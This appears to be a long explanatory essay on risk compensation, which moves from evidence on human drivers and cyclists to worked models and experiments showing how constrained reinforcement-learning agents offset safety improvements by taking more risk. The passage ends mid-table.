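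A bicycle helmet is easy to notice, but it protects the cyclist only when their head hits something. The evidence that helmets change behaviour is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, reviews one experiment in which helmets had no effect on cycling speed and another in which men, but not women, rode significantly faster with a helmet. It also cites a survey in which cyclists who always wore a helmet reported more risky situations than those who did not. The survey result could equally mean that riding in risky places leads people to wear helmets.

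*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of earlier meta-analyses, found it unclear whether any change in behaviour makes injuries more or less likely. It concluded that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any such effect. In one of the meta-analyses, adjusting for a theoretical amount of risk compensation hardly changed the estimated benefit of helmets. This is limited reassurance because the underlying data come from cyclists who crashed and so, like police reports on car crashes, can miss an increase in the number of crashes.

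Protective gear may increase risk taking even when it does not reduce the risk in question. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which adults wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The participants believed that the headgear was only there to hold the tracker, and the task involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. Those in helmets still scored higher on measures of risk taking and sensation seeking.

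Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety, which made them bolder in general. If they are right, some compensation does not come from weighing gains against losses and could not be predicted that way. But a laboratory score is weak evidence of how someone will act at a junction, and helmet experiments on actual cycling do not show a consistent effect of this kind.

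Elvik expected people to compensate less for an airbag than for better brakes because brakes give the driver feedback at every stop, while an airbag gives none in normal driving. A Norwegian analysis that Vrolix cites did find more compensation for anti-lock brakes than for airbags. But in American insurance data, when driver airbags became standard in 21 car models, injury claims rose relative to other cars in 16 of them. A larger analysis of four pairs of model years found an increase in two pairs and no effect in the other two. Claims data don't record how people drove, so they can't separate a change in driving from a change in who bought the cars.

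### When risk pays: motor racing

Racing drivers meet all four conditions about as fully as anyone could. They know their cars well, may die in them, win by going faster than everyone else, and can choose how hard to push at every corner. If compensation is ever complete, it should be complete among racing drivers.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers between 1963 and 1973 became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The offset share for driver casualties is therefore about 1, the largest in these studies apart from the uncertain Munich result.

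The estimates also contradict Elvik's prediction that drivers respond least to protection that only makes accidents more survivable. Formula One drivers responded more strongly when the analysis considered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. A possible explanation is that ordinary motorists rarely think about what would happen in a crash, whereas racing drivers of that period had often seen one and knew their chances of survival had improved without having to feel a difference in how the car drove.

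An average over eleven seasons of one sport can hide large differences between the effects of individual safety changes. The people studied had also chosen a very dangerous career. The result shows that complete compensation can occur when the whole purpose of an activity is speed, but it is weak evidence about how a parent driving to school would behave.

### Freedom to change, and what people change

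Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor's *Risk homeostasis theory* describes three ways people could cancel a change in risk: behaving differently within the activity, switching to another way of doing it, or avoiding the danger altogether. Someone with safer tyres might drive faster on an icy road, drive instead of taking the train, or go out on a night when they would once have stayed at home. A study that measures only speed would miss the second and third.

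Adaptive cruise control illustrates how this can mislead researchers. The system holds the driver's chosen speed and slows down to keep a set distance from the car ahead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied 40 Boston-area drivers for four weeks in cars with the system. Bellon reported for Reuters that the drivers were more likely to speed with it on. The institute calculated that their faster cruising implied a 10% higher risk of a fatal crash.

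That figure comes from a formula relating speed to risk, not from observed crashes. It also leaves out any crashes the system prevents by reacting faster than a person. Adaptive cruise control would have to cut the risk at any given speed by about 9% to offset the faster driving, since 1.10 × 0.91 is roughly 1. If it cut the risk by 20%, the faster driving would reduce the net gain to 12%, an offset share of 0.4. The researchers said they did not know whether the system's benefits outweighed the extra speed, so the claim that it makes driving more dangerous goes further than the evidence.

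Two other groups of drivers changed their speed in opposite directions. AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) compares 30 people who drove their own cars for about a year with 120 who borrowed a car for four weeks. All the cars could control speed and steering at the same time. Trained observers watched short video clips and recorded whether the driver was speeding.

| Drivers | Clips with speeding, systems off | Clips with speeding, systems on |
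|---|---|---|
| Owners, about one year | 17.5% | 11% |
| Borrowers, four weeks | 16% | 19% |

The owners sped less with the systems on, but their odds of doing something besides driving rose by 50%, and their odds of doing a task that took their eyes or hands away from driving rose by 80%. Borrowers were less likely to be distracted with the systems on than when driving manually. The AAA Foundation suggests that people first explore a new system, and start to look away from the road later, once they trust it. The two groups differed in other ways too, including the detailed training that borrowers received, so this explanation remains a guess.

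The extra distraction had no detectable effect on near-crashes and similar events among the owners. Earlier experiments suggest it would matter when adaptive cruise control can't handle a situation, such as a stationary queue, because a driver who has handed over the task may not have time to take it back. In one simulator study that Vrolix describes, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed to respond. On a test track, 18 drivers had to react to the brake lights of the car in front, and they reacted within a safe time about a third less often when using the system.

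Rules can restrict one behaviour and leave others free. Jackson's experiment tested 24 students with driving licences in a simulator, with speed limits of 60 and 40 km/h. Half the drivers expected mild enforcement and half expected strict enforcement. Average moving speed fell from 36 km/h at the higher limit to 31 at the lower one under strict enforcement, but only from 37 to 35 under mild enforcement. The lower limit made no significant difference to accidents in either group. The drivers made more steering corrections at the higher limit, which suggests that they paid closer attention when they drove faster. However, with only 24 people in ten-minute sessions, a modest change in accidents could easily have gone undetected.

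### Warnings that help and warnings that don't

The four conditions work less well for systems that warn the driver. *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings* (Yang, Agarwal and Konana, 2025) uses a large carmaker's sensor data on how people drove cars sold in 2018 and 2019. According to Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, the data covered 195,743 vehicles, some with warning systems and some without. The researchers counted how many times a day each car braked hard or sped, and controlled for vehicle features and driver demographics.

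Blind-spot detection reduced hard braking by 6.76% and speeding by 9.34%. Lane-departure and forward-collision warnings, which the researchers grouped together, increased hard braking by 5.65% and speeding by 5.34%. Both effects grew with time. Each additional month with blind-spot detection reduced speeding by another 0.40%, and each additional month with the other warnings increased it by another 0.32%.

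All these warnings are noticeable and affect the driver, who has the same reasons and freedom to hurry whichever system is fitted. Hedlund's conditions therefore give no reason to expect opposite results. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to two modes of thinking. In their account, a blind-spot alert leaves drivers time to reflect, so they learn from it and improve. A collision warning requires an immediate reaction, so drivers learn little from it and can rely on the next warning.

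The sensor data cannot test that explanation, because they record what the car did and not what the driver was thinking. Some of the additional hard braking may simply be drivers responding to forward-collision warnings, which are meant to make them brake. That doesn't explain the additional speeding, which is better evidence of compensation.

These changes in driving had little effect on safety in any case. Yang and colleagues estimate that more hard braking reduced the collision benefit of the urgent warnings by 1.71%, and that more speeding reduced it by 1.66%. Taken as shares of the benefit, these are offset shares of about 0.02 each, or 0.03 together if the effects add up. A 5% change in how often people speed can be easy to detect across nearly 200,000 cars and still offset almost none of the protection.

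### When the reward rises

People also take more or less risk when the payoffs change and the protection stays the same. Jackson tested this in a simulator by varying the penalty for an accident. Each driver completed four ten-minute sessions and believed that every second saved would earn 5 cents. An accident cost 50 cents in two sessions and $2 in the other two. Accidents included hitting an object, running a red light, and crossing the centre line three times.

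The higher penalty cut accidents by about half. Drivers ran 0.43 red lights per session on average instead of 1.02, and crossed the centre line 0.83 times instead of 1.31. They did not drive significantly slower. Risky driving in this experiment was mainly careless driving, and the higher penalty made drivers more careful.

If drivers care only about money, cutting the penalty from $2 to 50 cents has the same effect on their choices as quadrupling the bonus for speed. Jackson's result therefore tentatively suggests that much higher pay for fast driving could double accidents, but he never changed the bonus, and people may respond differently to a fine and a reward of the same size.

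The drivers' expected losses also doubled, because accidents became four times as expensive but only half as frequent. Wilde's theory might seem to require that total losses stay constant. Jackson replied that crashing in front of an experimenter is unpleasant even without a fine. If the embarrassment cost $1 per accident, the full cost of each accident would have risen from $1.50 to $3, and halving the number of accidents would have kept the total constant. He had no measure of that cost, so the experiment can't distinguish Wilde's theory from the ordinary idea that people do less of something when it becomes more expensive.

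Racing prizes show that the way an organiser divides the money can matter more than the amount. Suppose a driver is second with one lap left. An attempt to pass has a 50% chance of winning the race, a 30% chance of leaving the driver second and a 20% chance of a crash that forfeits all prize money. The expected prizes are:

| First prize / second prize | Stay second | Try to pass |
|---|---|---|
| $55,000 / $45,000 | $45,000 | $41,000 |
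| $110,000 / $90,000 | $90,000 | $82,000 |
| $80,000 / $20,000 | $20,000 | $46,000 |

Moving money from second place to first makes the attempt worthwhile, even though the total prize money is the same as in the first row. Doubling both prizes does not, because the driver then has twice as much to lose. Economists call a contest that pays by rank a tournament, and the difference between the prizes its spread.

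Evidence from American stock-car racing fits the theory. Humphreys and Frick (2019), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, analysed 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009 and found that races with a larger prize spread had higher average speeds, after accounting for track length, the number of entrants and the number of caution flags, which officials use to slow the field. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, also used motor-racing data. They found that the spread affected drivers' performance and safety, and that these effects peaked at higher spreads. How organisers distributed the prizes had little influence on performance once they controlled for the spread in dollars.

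Outside racing, the distinction between pay for speed and pay in general is just as important. Take a courier who earns a bonus for each delivery and would lose the job after a serious crash. Hurrying is worthwhile if:

extra bonus > extra chance of a crash × (loss from injury + value of keeping the job)

Suppose hurrying for a week earns an extra $20 and raises the chance of a serious crash by 1 in 1,000. The courier values avoiding the injury at $10,000, and the job is worth $15,000 more than the best alternative. The expected loss is $25, so the courier doesn't hurry. If the employer raises the weekly gain from hurrying to $30, the courier hurries. If the employer also raises basic pay until the job is worth $30,000 more than the alternative, the expected loss becomes $40 and the courier slows down again.

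Higher basic pay can make people safer, even though it is a larger reward, because it makes the job more valuable to them. This may help explain why better-paid truck drivers have had fewer crashes. But many truckers earn by the mile, so a higher rate also makes each additional mile more tempting. A company that pays well can also choose more careful applicants and keep experienced drivers, so fewer crashes at better-paying companies do not show that any particular driver became more careful after a raise.

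There is less evidence from building sites. *Grounded Theory and Social Psychology Approach to Investigating the Formation* proposes that a tight schedule and a wish for more income can lead construction workers to act unsafely even when they know the danger. It offers a framework for explaining behaviour but does not estimate how many accidents an increase in piece rates would cause.

An employer can also pay for safety directly. Wilde, who recommended this approach, describes two American mines with incentive plans that researchers followed for 11 and 12 years. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their original level at one mine and about 2% at the other, and the benefit was at least 13 times the cost every year. Wilde saw no sign of the effect wearing off, but *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control*, a 2024 study of worker incentives, reports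 that money works better than other rewards in most earlier research but that its effect steadily shrinks. A bonus for few lost days also gives an injured miner a reason to return early or not report the injury, so lost days could fall much further than injuries did.

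## What does theory predict when a reward-cost agent becomes safer or better paid?

An agent's designers specify what it values, so in a simple enough case they can calculate how it should respond to a safer environment or a higher reward. For human drivers, researchers have to measure offset shares on the road, because they can't look up how much a driver values time against injury.

Consider a warehouse robot that chooses one speed, x, for all its driving. Its reward and cost for a run are:

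reward = r × (12x − x²)

cost = k × x²

The numbers are invented, but the shapes of the curves are plausible. With r = 1, the reward rises to 36 at a speed of 6, then falls because the robot starts to drop parcels. The cost grows with the square of speed, as stopping distance and impact energy do. The hazard, k, is the harm at a speed of 1, and better brakes or softer bumpers lower it. Halving k halves the cost at every speed, so a robot that keeps the same speed does half the harm.

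### A fixed price for risk

A fixed-penalty agent maximises reward minus λ times cost:

r(12x − x²) − λkx²

At the best speed, going slightly faster earns just as much extra reward as it adds in penalty. The extra reward per unit of speed is 12r − 2rx and the extra penalty is 2λkx. Setting them equal gives:

x = 6r ÷ (r + λk)

The table shows what happens with r = 1 and λ = 1 as the hazard halves three times. Each offset share compares a row with the row above it.

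| Hazard k | Speed | Cost if speed had not changed | Actual cost | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | | 8 | |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 4 | 5.76 | 0.44 |

The first improvement makes the robot do more harm. The second loses about three quarters of its expected gain, and the third loses less than half. Over all three, the cost should have fallen from 8 to 1 but fell only to 5.76, an offset share of 0.68.

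The robot offsets less of a safety gain when it already moves fast, because it has less room to speed up usefully. When the hazard halves, the share of the gain it offsets is (new speed / old speed)² − 1, so it must go 41% faster to cancel the whole gain. It can easily do that from a speed of 2, but from 4.8 it would need to reach about 6.8, and no speed above 6 is worthwhile.

For a very small improvement in safety, the offset share is 2 × (1 − x/6), or twice the unused fraction of the robot's useful speed. The share is above 1 when the robot drives at less than half its useful maximum, so making the world safer increases cost until the robot reaches that speed and reduces it afterward. Cost therefore peaks at a speed of 3, which the robot reaches when k = r/λ, or k = 1 in the example.

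A higher penalty moves the peak. With λ = 4, halving the hazard from 2 to 1 raises the cost from 0.89 to 1.44, an offset share of 2.24. This robot does far less harm than the one with λ = 1, but it offsets a larger share of the improvement because the heavy penalty keeps it well below its top speed, which leaves it more room to speed up. A large offset share therefore does not mean that an agent is dangerous.

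The owner can still benefit from better brakes when the share is above 1. In the first halving, the reward rises from 20 to 27 while the cost rises from 8 to 9. If a unit of harm really offsets one unit of reward, the owner gains 6. The brakes leave the owner worse off only if a unit of harm offsets more than 7 units of reward, in which case the designers set λ much too low.

### How far the result depends on the example

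The exact shares depend on the curves. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, an economics textbook chapter, models a driver who always fully offsets better safety features. Driving intensity equals the quality of the safety features times the accident risk, and the driver maximises intensity × (1 − risk). The driver therefore does best at a 50% risk, whatever the quality of the features. Doubling the quality from 1 to 2 would cut the risk to 25% if the driver did nothing, but the driver doubles intensity from 0.5 to 1 and the risk stays at 50%. Each extra unit of intensity is worth the same in this model, whereas extra speed is worth less and less to the robot.

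In *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, Hause (2006) modeled expected accident losses, using a single number, the coefficient of diminishing returns, to measure the marginal offset. Hause derived the conditions under which the offset exceeds the direct benefit, and found that more risk-averse people offset relatively more. The robot's objective has no risk aversion because it counts only average reward and average cost.

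The direction of the response is more robust than its size, provided the protection cuts harm by the same proportion at every speed. Such protection shrinks the penalty for going faster but leaves the reward unchanged, so a fixed-penalty agent never slows down in response. Other kinds of protection can have the opposite effect. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, distinguish devices that make accidents milder, such as airbags, from devices that make them less likely. In their model, milder accidents always lead people to take less care. A device that prevents accidents can lead to more care or less, depending on whether it makes a person's own care more effective. They suggest that better brakes may make paying attention more effective, while rumble strips at the edge of the road make being well rested less important.

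The robot could respond in the same way. At k = 1 it drives at a speed of 3 with a cost of 9. Its owner then installs emergency braking that prevents all harm up to a speed of 2.5 but a quarter of the harm above that. Driving at 2.5 now earns 23.75 with no penalty, while any faster speed earns at most 20.6 after the penalty. The robot slows to 2.5 and its cost falls to 0. The expected fall was 2.25 and the actual fall is 9, so the offset share is −3.

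Hoy and Polborn also show how a free safety device can leave everyone worse off. In their model, each person's risk depends partly on how careful others are. If the device makes everyone less careful, the added danger from others can exceed its direct benefit. A group of robots could have the same problem if each robot's cost includes only the damage to itself.

The agent's behavior can also jump suddenly, which smooth curves don't show. Suppose the robot can choose only between a short route, with reward 30 and cost 10k, and a long one, with reward 10 and cost 2k. With λ = 1, it takes the long route whenever the hazard k is above 2.5. As k falls from 4 to 2, the robot switches to the short route and its cost rises from 8 to 20, an offset share of 4. When k halves again, the robot has no riskier route to switch to, so the share is 0.

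Agents can be just as sensitive to the size of the penalty. In one task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents trained with a penalty of 1 earned high rewards but incurred massive costs, while agents trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

### A budget for risk

A budget agent with a cost limit of 8 drives as fast as the limit allows, as long as going faster still pays. Its speed is the square root of 8/k:

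| Hazard k | Speed | Reward | Cost | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 25.9 | 8 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5.66 | 35.9 | 8 | 0.24 |

The offset share is 1 in every row after the first. The owner gets no reduction in harm, and the whole improvement goes into faster deliveries. As long as the limit binds before and after the change, the cost equals the limit both times, whatever the shape of the reward curve.

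At k = 2/9, the robot reaches a speed of 6 with a cost of exactly 8. If the hazard falls any further, the limit no longer constrains the robot. At k = 0.1, for example, it still drives at 6 and its cost is 3.6. Further improvements then reduce harm in full because the robot does not speed up to offset them. Designers who want better equipment to reduce the harm a budget agent causes must therefore lower the limit when they install the equipment, or wait until the agent would gain no reward from taking more risk.

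The multiplier in the last column is the penalty per unit of risk that keeps the robot at its limit. It also measures how much reward the robot would gain, per unit, from a slightly higher limit. At k = 2, raising the limit from 8 to 9 lets the robot drive at 2.12 instead of 2. Its reward rises from 20 to 20.96, a gain of 0.96, which is close to the multiplier of 1.

Economists call this a shadow price. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a machine with a power limit, where the multiplier estimates the dollars saved by raising the limit by one kilowatt. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions from a network of linked facts, and treats one multiplier as the accuracy gained per extra token of text and another as the gain per extra step.

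A shadow price is reliable only for small changes. If the robot's limit rises from 8 to 18, a multiplier of 1 predicts a gain of 10, but the actual gain is 7. If the limit rises from 8 to 100, the predicted gain is 92 but the actual gain is only 16, because the limit no longer binds above 72.

As the world becomes safer, the multiplier in the table first rises from 1 to 1.12 and falls only later, as the robot approaches its useful maximum speed. It rises at first because, as the fixed-penalty robot shows, keeping the multiplier at 1 when the hazard halves would let cost climb to 9. The training procedure has to raise the multiplier to bring cost back to 8. A rise in the multiplier after a safety upgrade therefore does not necessarily mean that the upgrade failed.

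Some designers apply a fixed penalty only to cost above a limit. *CSPO* (2026) explains that if this penalty grows smoothly, for instance with the square of the excess, it typically has to be infinitely strong to enforce the limit exactly. With a limit of 8, k = 2 and a penalty of 5 times the squared excess, the robot settles at a cost of 8.10. This agent behaves almost like a budget agent even though nobody adjusts its penalty, because the penalty for each additional unit of cost rises with the excess. Very strong penalties can make training noisier and the agent overly cautious.

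### A hard limit on speed

If a rule forbids speeds above 2, the robot drives at 2 in every case. Its cost halves each time the hazard halves, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, so the offset share is 0. The owner gets the full safety gain but no extra speed. At k = 0.25, the robot still earns 20, compared with 34.6 for the fixed-penalty robot.

The share is 0 because the rule specifies a behaviour that doesn't depend on the brakes. A different rule might require the robot always to be able to stop within 8 metres. If its stopping distance at speed x is kx² metres, better brakes lower k and allow it to drive at 2.83, then 4, then 5.66, the same speeds as the budget agent. This rule permits full compensation, even though it is just as absolute as the rule that prevents it. The result is close to the behaviour of Gibson and Crooks's driver, who keeps the same relative margin after getting better brakes.

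A fixed speed limit also prevents useful adjustment when the environment becomes more dangerous. If spilled oil raises k from 2 to 4, the speed-limited robot stays at 2 and its cost doubles to 16. The budget robot slows to 1.41 and, once it has adapted, keeps its cost at 8. The fixed-penalty robot slows to 1.2 and its cost falls to 5.76.

Designers can also reverse the problem by setting a required level of performance and minimising harm. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) set a minimum speed for its agents and trained them to use as little power as possible while meeting it. A warehouse robot told to minimise cost while driving at a speed of at least 2 would drive at exactly 2, whatever the hazard. Its offset share would be 0 even without a rule against driving faster, because extra speed brings no reward.

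### Doubling the reward

Now leave the hazard at 2 and raise r, the reward for every delivery.

| Reward scale r | Fixed-penalty speed | Fixed-penalty cost | Budget speed | Budget cost | Budget multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 46.1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The first doubling of the reward more than doubles the harm done by the fixed-penalty robot, and each later doubling increases the harm by a smaller proportion. The robot's best speed depends only on λk/r, so doubling the reward, halving the penalty or halving the hazard raises it from 2 to 3. Halving the hazard also makes each unit of speed less harmful, so the harm is then 9, compared with 18 after either of the other changes.

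For the budget robot, the higher reward makes each unit of allowed cost twice as valuable, so the multiplier doubles and behaviour stays the same. Stooke and colleagues state the general rule that if two problems differ only in that one multiplies every reward by some factor, they have the same best policy, and the multiplier must grow by that factor. The speed-limited robot also stays at 2, since its limit applies whatever the reward.

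The budget robot's cost returns to 8 only after the multiplier λ has adjusted. Just after the reward doubles, λ is still 1, so the robot's best speed is 3, with a cost of 18. Suppose each update adds 0.01 times the excess cost to λ, and the robot fully adapts between updates. The first update raises λ to 1.1. After ten updates, λ is about 1.57 and the average cost is still 10.9. A budget agent can therefore do a lot of extra harm on the way to the same final behaviour. Stooke and colleagues note that the settings that control the multiplier must also grow with the reward, or the adjustment will take relatively longer.

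Designers face the same scaling problem when they reuse a fixed penalty in a different task. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) observed in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that tasks with higher attainable rewards needed larger penalties to keep agents within their limits. They also noted that an agent's reward grows during training. A penalty large enough for a skilled agent may outweigh the small rewards an agent earns early in training, so that it learns only to avoid the penalty.

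These results apply when all the robot's rewards rise in proportion and the penalty stays the same. A flat bonus of 10 per run changes nothing, because the robot gets it at any speed. If there is no separate penalty and a crash only ends the run, doubling all rewards also has no effect, for the same reason that doubling both prizes did not tempt the racing driver to pass. A bonus for every minute without a crash would make the robot more careful.

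A higher reward rate can even slow an agent down. For example, a robot that must earn a reward of at least 20 per run and otherwise minimises cost drives at a speed of 2 when r = 1. When r = 2, it can earn 20 at a speed of 0.9, and its cost falls from 8 to 1.6. Whether a higher reward rate makes an agent more reckless depends on whether its designers built it to maximise reward or only to reach a required minimum.

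### Which agent resembles which driver?

The fixed-penalty agent resembles Peltzman's driver, who weighs the value of speed against the expected loss from a crash. Winston and colleagues describe an airbag as making driving intensity "cheaper", and a lower k does the same for the robot. Higher pay similarly encourages both to take more risk. In Robertson's summary of the theory, drivers' "demand for risk" depends partly on their wish to earn more, and risky driving leaves them more time to earn.

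The resemblance between drivers and robots is weaker here because a better-paid driver may also lose more income after an injury, while a robot's penalty stays at the value its designers set. If r and λ both double, the robot's speed doesn't change, so a driver whose gains and losses grow in proportion has no reason to drive faster.

The other difference is that safer equipment affects a driver in two ways, which LibreTexts calls the substitution effect and the income effect. It makes speed less dangerous, which tempts the driver to take more risk. It also makes the driver better off, and a better-off driver wants less of anything unpleasant, including risk. The robot always trades reward for cost at the same rate, λ, so it has no income effect to offset the substitution effect.

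The budget agent resembles Wilde's driver, with the cost limit in place of the target level of risk. However, Wilde's driver takes more risk when risk falls below the target, while the budget agent can stay below its limit. At k = 0.1, the budget robot drives at 6 and accepts a cost of 3.6, well below its limit. A robot with a target cost of 8 would speed up to 8.94 to reach it, and its reward would fall from 36 to 27.3. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* describes Wilde's target as a comfortable level of risk, but a budget agent's objective doesn't reward risk itself, so the agent takes more risk only if that earns more reward.

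Wilde's target level of risk is also the driver's own, whereas the designers choose the agent's cost limit. In John Adams's version of the theory, higher rewards can make people willing to take more risk. The agent's cost limit stays the same when rewards increase, unless the designers raise it.

The unit of the limit also matters, as it did in Wilde's defence of the theory. When k falls from 2 to 0.5, the budget robot doubles its speed and keeps its cost per run at 8. If each run is one trip of fixed length, the robot can make twice as many trips a day, which would double its daily cost. The offset share is then 1 per trip but 2.33 per day. A limit on cost per day would prevent that increase.

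A fixed-penalty agent can also offset a safety improvement completely, so a complete offset does not prove that an agent has a budget. Suppose a fixed-penalty robot's reward is 16 times the natural logarithm of its speed, and λ = 1. Its best speed always gives kx² = 8, so it drives at the same speeds as the budget robot in the table and has an offset share of 1 after every safety improvement. The two robots differ when the reward doubles, because the fixed-penalty robot's cost rises to 16 while the budget robot's cost returns to 8.

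The evidence on human drivers has the same problem. The offset share in the Formula One estimates is about 1, which could mean either that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk or that extra speed never loses its value to them. Changes in safety alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a change in prize money might.

### When a frozen policy compensates

All these results assume that the agent finds its best behaviour in the new conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* makes the same point about shadow prices, which predict the best result after re-solving the problem, not the result of keeping the old solution. A robot whose training has stopped still follows the old solution, but that solution is a rule for choosing actions and may already include a response to the hazard.

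Suppose half of a budget robot's training runs have k = 2 and half have k = 1, and its average cost across all runs is limited to 8.5. The robot can measure how well its brakes grip, so it knows which hazard it faces. One multiplier applies to all its runs. At λ = 1, the robot drives at speed 2 when k = 2 and at speed 3 when k = 1. The costs are 8 and 9, which average 8.5, so the multiplier settles at 1.

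If the designers freeze this policy and improve the brakes from k = 2 to k = 1, the robot speeds up from 2 to 3 without any new learning. Its cost rises from 8 to 9, which is an offset share of 1.25. The cost then stays above the limit of 8.5, because the limit covered a mix of conditions and the robot now meets only one of them.

A robot that cannot sense the hazard must use one speed in both cases. Its fastest speed within the limit is 2.38, which causes harm of 11.33 when k = 2 and 5.67 when k = 1. Better brakes therefore halve the harm, as the engineers would expect.

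| Robot | Speed and cost at k = 2 | Speed and cost at k = 1 | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, senses the hazard | 2, cost 8 | 3, cost 9 | 1.25 |
| Frozen, cannot sense it | 2.38, cost 11.33 | 2.38, cost 5.67 | 0 |
| Retrained for each hazard | 2.06, cost 8.5 | 2.92, cost 8.5 | 1 |

The robot that senses the hazard behaves like a fixed-penalty agent across the conditions it trained on, even though its designers gave it a budget. The budget holds the average cost over all those conditions at 8.5, but lets the robot incur more cost in conditions where taking risks earns more reward. To keep the cost at 8.5 in each condition, the designers would need a separate limit and multiplier for each one.

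A robot can learn to use a hazard sensor only if the hazard varies during training. If it trained only at k = 2, nothing in training taught it to connect the sensor reading to its speed, and the theory doesn't predict what it will do at k = 1. A policy that remembers earlier steps in the same run, like those Stooke and colleagues trained, may not need a dedicated sensor. If the hazard varied in training, such a policy could learn to test its brakes at the start of a run and choose its speed accordingly. It would then adapt to better brakes without any change to its network's weights.

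The same distinction applies to pay. A frozen policy cannot respond to a change in the reward formula, because the formula only matters during training. But if the robot sees the price of each delivery before it sets off, and prices varied in training, it may already have learned to hurry for deliveries that pay more. With one multiplier for all deliveries, a budget agent would also take more risk on higher-paying deliveries and less on lower-paying ones, while its average safety cost stayed at the limit.

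## Do trained agents behave as the theory predicts?

The evidence so far suggests that trained agents behave only partly as the theory predicts. Budget agents use most of their cost limit, which is the core of the prediction that they will offset a safety gain by taking more risk. Agents with a fixed penalty are less well tested. No published experiment appears to have made a task less hazardous and then retrained a Lagrangian agent on it, so the evidence comes from experiments that changed something else, such as the limit, the size of the rewards, or the failure probability the designers would accept.

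The theory also assumes that the agent has found its best behaviour and that the multiplier λ has settled. In real training, both change at the same time, and each adjusts to an out-of-date version of the other.

### How the multiplier finds its level

The standard rule updates λ by adding a constant times the current excess cost. Unless λ has hit zero, it is therefore proportional to the running total, or integral, of the excesses, which is why Stooke and colleagues call the rule integral control, with the cost limit as its setpoint.

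An integral controller leaves no lasting error, because λ keeps changing until cost equals the limit. But it responds to past costs. Suppose an agent's cost would settle at 45 − 10λ if λ were held fixed. With a limit of 25, the right value of λ is 2. The agent starts at λ = 0 with a cost of 45. Each update increases λ by 0.02 times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, and the agent's cost then moves a fifth of the way to the level where it would settle.

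After six updates λ is almost exactly 2, but the agent hasn't fully adjusted and its cost is still 34, so λ keeps rising. It peaks at 2.5 after twelve updates, just as cost falls below the limit. That value is too high, and it pushes cost down to 22 before λ comes back down. Cost later rises slightly above the limit again, and its swings keep getting smaller.

Stooke and colleagues explain the swings with an equation that John Platt and Alan Barr derived in 1988:

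ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0

x stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, ẋ for their rate of change and ẍ for their acceleration. The function g(x) is cost minus the limit, ∇g(x) is the direction in which cost rises fastest, and α is the constant in the update of λ. A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the middle term slows it down like friction. If the middle term is too weak, the policy overshoots the limit and swings back.

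The proportional term added to λ responds to the current excess in cost and acts as extra friction. The added derivative term responds only when cost is rising, so it restrains the agent before cost reaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym tasks with the standard rule. Making λ react faster removed the overshoot and oscillation, but the agents earned less reward because λ jumped between extremes and interrupted their learning. The proportional term removed most of the overshoot and oscillation while λ still changed at a moderate pace, and the agents kept most of their reward.

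The overshoot could make an agent temporarily overcompensate for a safety improvement. If new equipment halved the cost of an agent at its limit, λ would start to fall and the agent would take more risk. Under the standard rule, λ could fall too far, and cost could exceed the limit before λ recovered. The offset share would then be above 1 for a while, even if it later settled at 1.

Stooke and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained a simple point-like robot with a cost limit of 10, then raised the limit to 35 after 5 million steps. In a second task, they raised it from 50 to 100. The agents' cost rose after the limit was raised, but it rose more gradually and overshot less with the derivative term.

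### Agents spend the budget

Raising the limit tells us more about safer equipment than it might seem to. Write the cost of a policy as k × H(π), where k is the hazard and H(π) depends only on behaviour, like the square of the warehouse robot's speed. The limit then requires:

k × H(π) ≤ d, which is the same as H(π) ≤ d ÷ k

Halving the hazard therefore permits the same policies as doubling the limit. The warehouse robot drives at a speed of 2.83 with a hazard of 1 and a limit of 8, and also with a hazard of 2 and a limit of 16. This holds for any protection, such as a softer bumper, that reduces all harm by the same proportion and changes nothing else. In these cases, an experiment comparing two limits can replace one comparing two hazards.

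Spoor and colleagues ran such an experiment on their eight tasks, which come from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They trained PPO-Lagrangian agents at two limits per task. PPO-Lagrangian is a common budget agent that combines PPO, a standard learning method, with the standard update of λ. They also trained agents with the fixed values of λ and with two other ways of setting λ at each limit. They repeated each setup ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs.

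In four of the tasks, a robot has to circle, reach a goal, press a button or push an object while avoiding certain areas or obstacles. The table gives averages over the last 5% of training, with the standard deviation across the ten runs after the ± sign. In the last column, raising the limit from 10 to 25 counts as a 60% cut in hazard.

| Task | Cost, limit 10 | Cost, limit 25 | Return, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Implied offset share |
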